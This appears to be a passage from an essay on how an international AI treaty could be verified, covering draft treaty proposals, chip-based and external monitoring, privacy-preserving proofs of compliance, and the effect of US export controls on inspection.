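Technical work could also help a treaty by making compliance possible to verify. Anthropic has pointed out that verification will be harder for AI than it was for the INF Treaty. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos." Anthropic added that whoever kept going while others paused could inherit the lead, and that earlier verification systems had taken decades to build.

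*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes that the United States and China each run their own verification effort. It takes its wording on satellites and other remote sensing from the ABM Treaty, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's methods of observation. The two countries would also have to supply declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The United States would lose its lead under such an agreement, and sensitive information could leak during inspections.

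Inspectors checking an AI treaty have to confirm that a country's declared data centres are doing only what it says they are, and find any data centres it has not declared. Nuclear inspectors call these tasks correctness and completeness. Satellites, power records and chip sales can help inspectors find undeclared data centres, because large ones are hard to hide. They are of little use for checking what a declared data centre is doing, since the same chips can serve customers by day and train a forbidden model at night.

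*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six largely independent ways to verify compliance for systems that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The methods overlap deliberately, so that a country would have to defeat several at once. That may be necessary if, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes, a government determined to cheat might spend billions of dollars on deceiving inspectors. Some of the technology does not exist yet, and nobody has tested the rest against an opponent with that much money.

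The hardest technical problem, which Coe and Vaynman identified, is proving compliance without giving away secrets. Cryptographers can prove that a computer ran a particular calculation without revealing all of its details. But the existing methods for AI models do not hide the model's architecture, its basic design, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

Inspections that expose fewer secrets would directly widen the bargaining range. Suppose a deal would gain the two sides 30 points in total, but inspections would expose secrets worth 20 points to each. The combined loss of 40 points exceeds the gain, so no way of splitting the gain would make the deal worthwhile for both sides. If better inspection devices cut the loss to 10 points each, 10 points would be left to share. This holds regardless of which country is ahead or by how much.

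Verification research and diplomacy complement each other because a treaty needs both a way to check compliance and governments that want an agreement. During the Cold War, the superpowers developed reconnaissance satellites to spy on each other, and by 1972 they could use those satellites to verify the ABM Treaty and SALT I. The negotiators did not have to wait for the technology to be invented. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow, and waiting for inspection tools would delay a treaty further. Researchers therefore have reason to build and test these tools before governments ask for them.

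The export controls that help the United States keep its lead could make the tools for verifying a treaty less useful. Inspectors could use records of chip sales to estimate how much computing power a country has, but the more the controls push China towards making its own chips, the fewer of these records American inspectors will be able to see. China is also unlikely to trust a monitor inside an American chip, so the two countries may need devices that their engineers design together or that each country can take apart.
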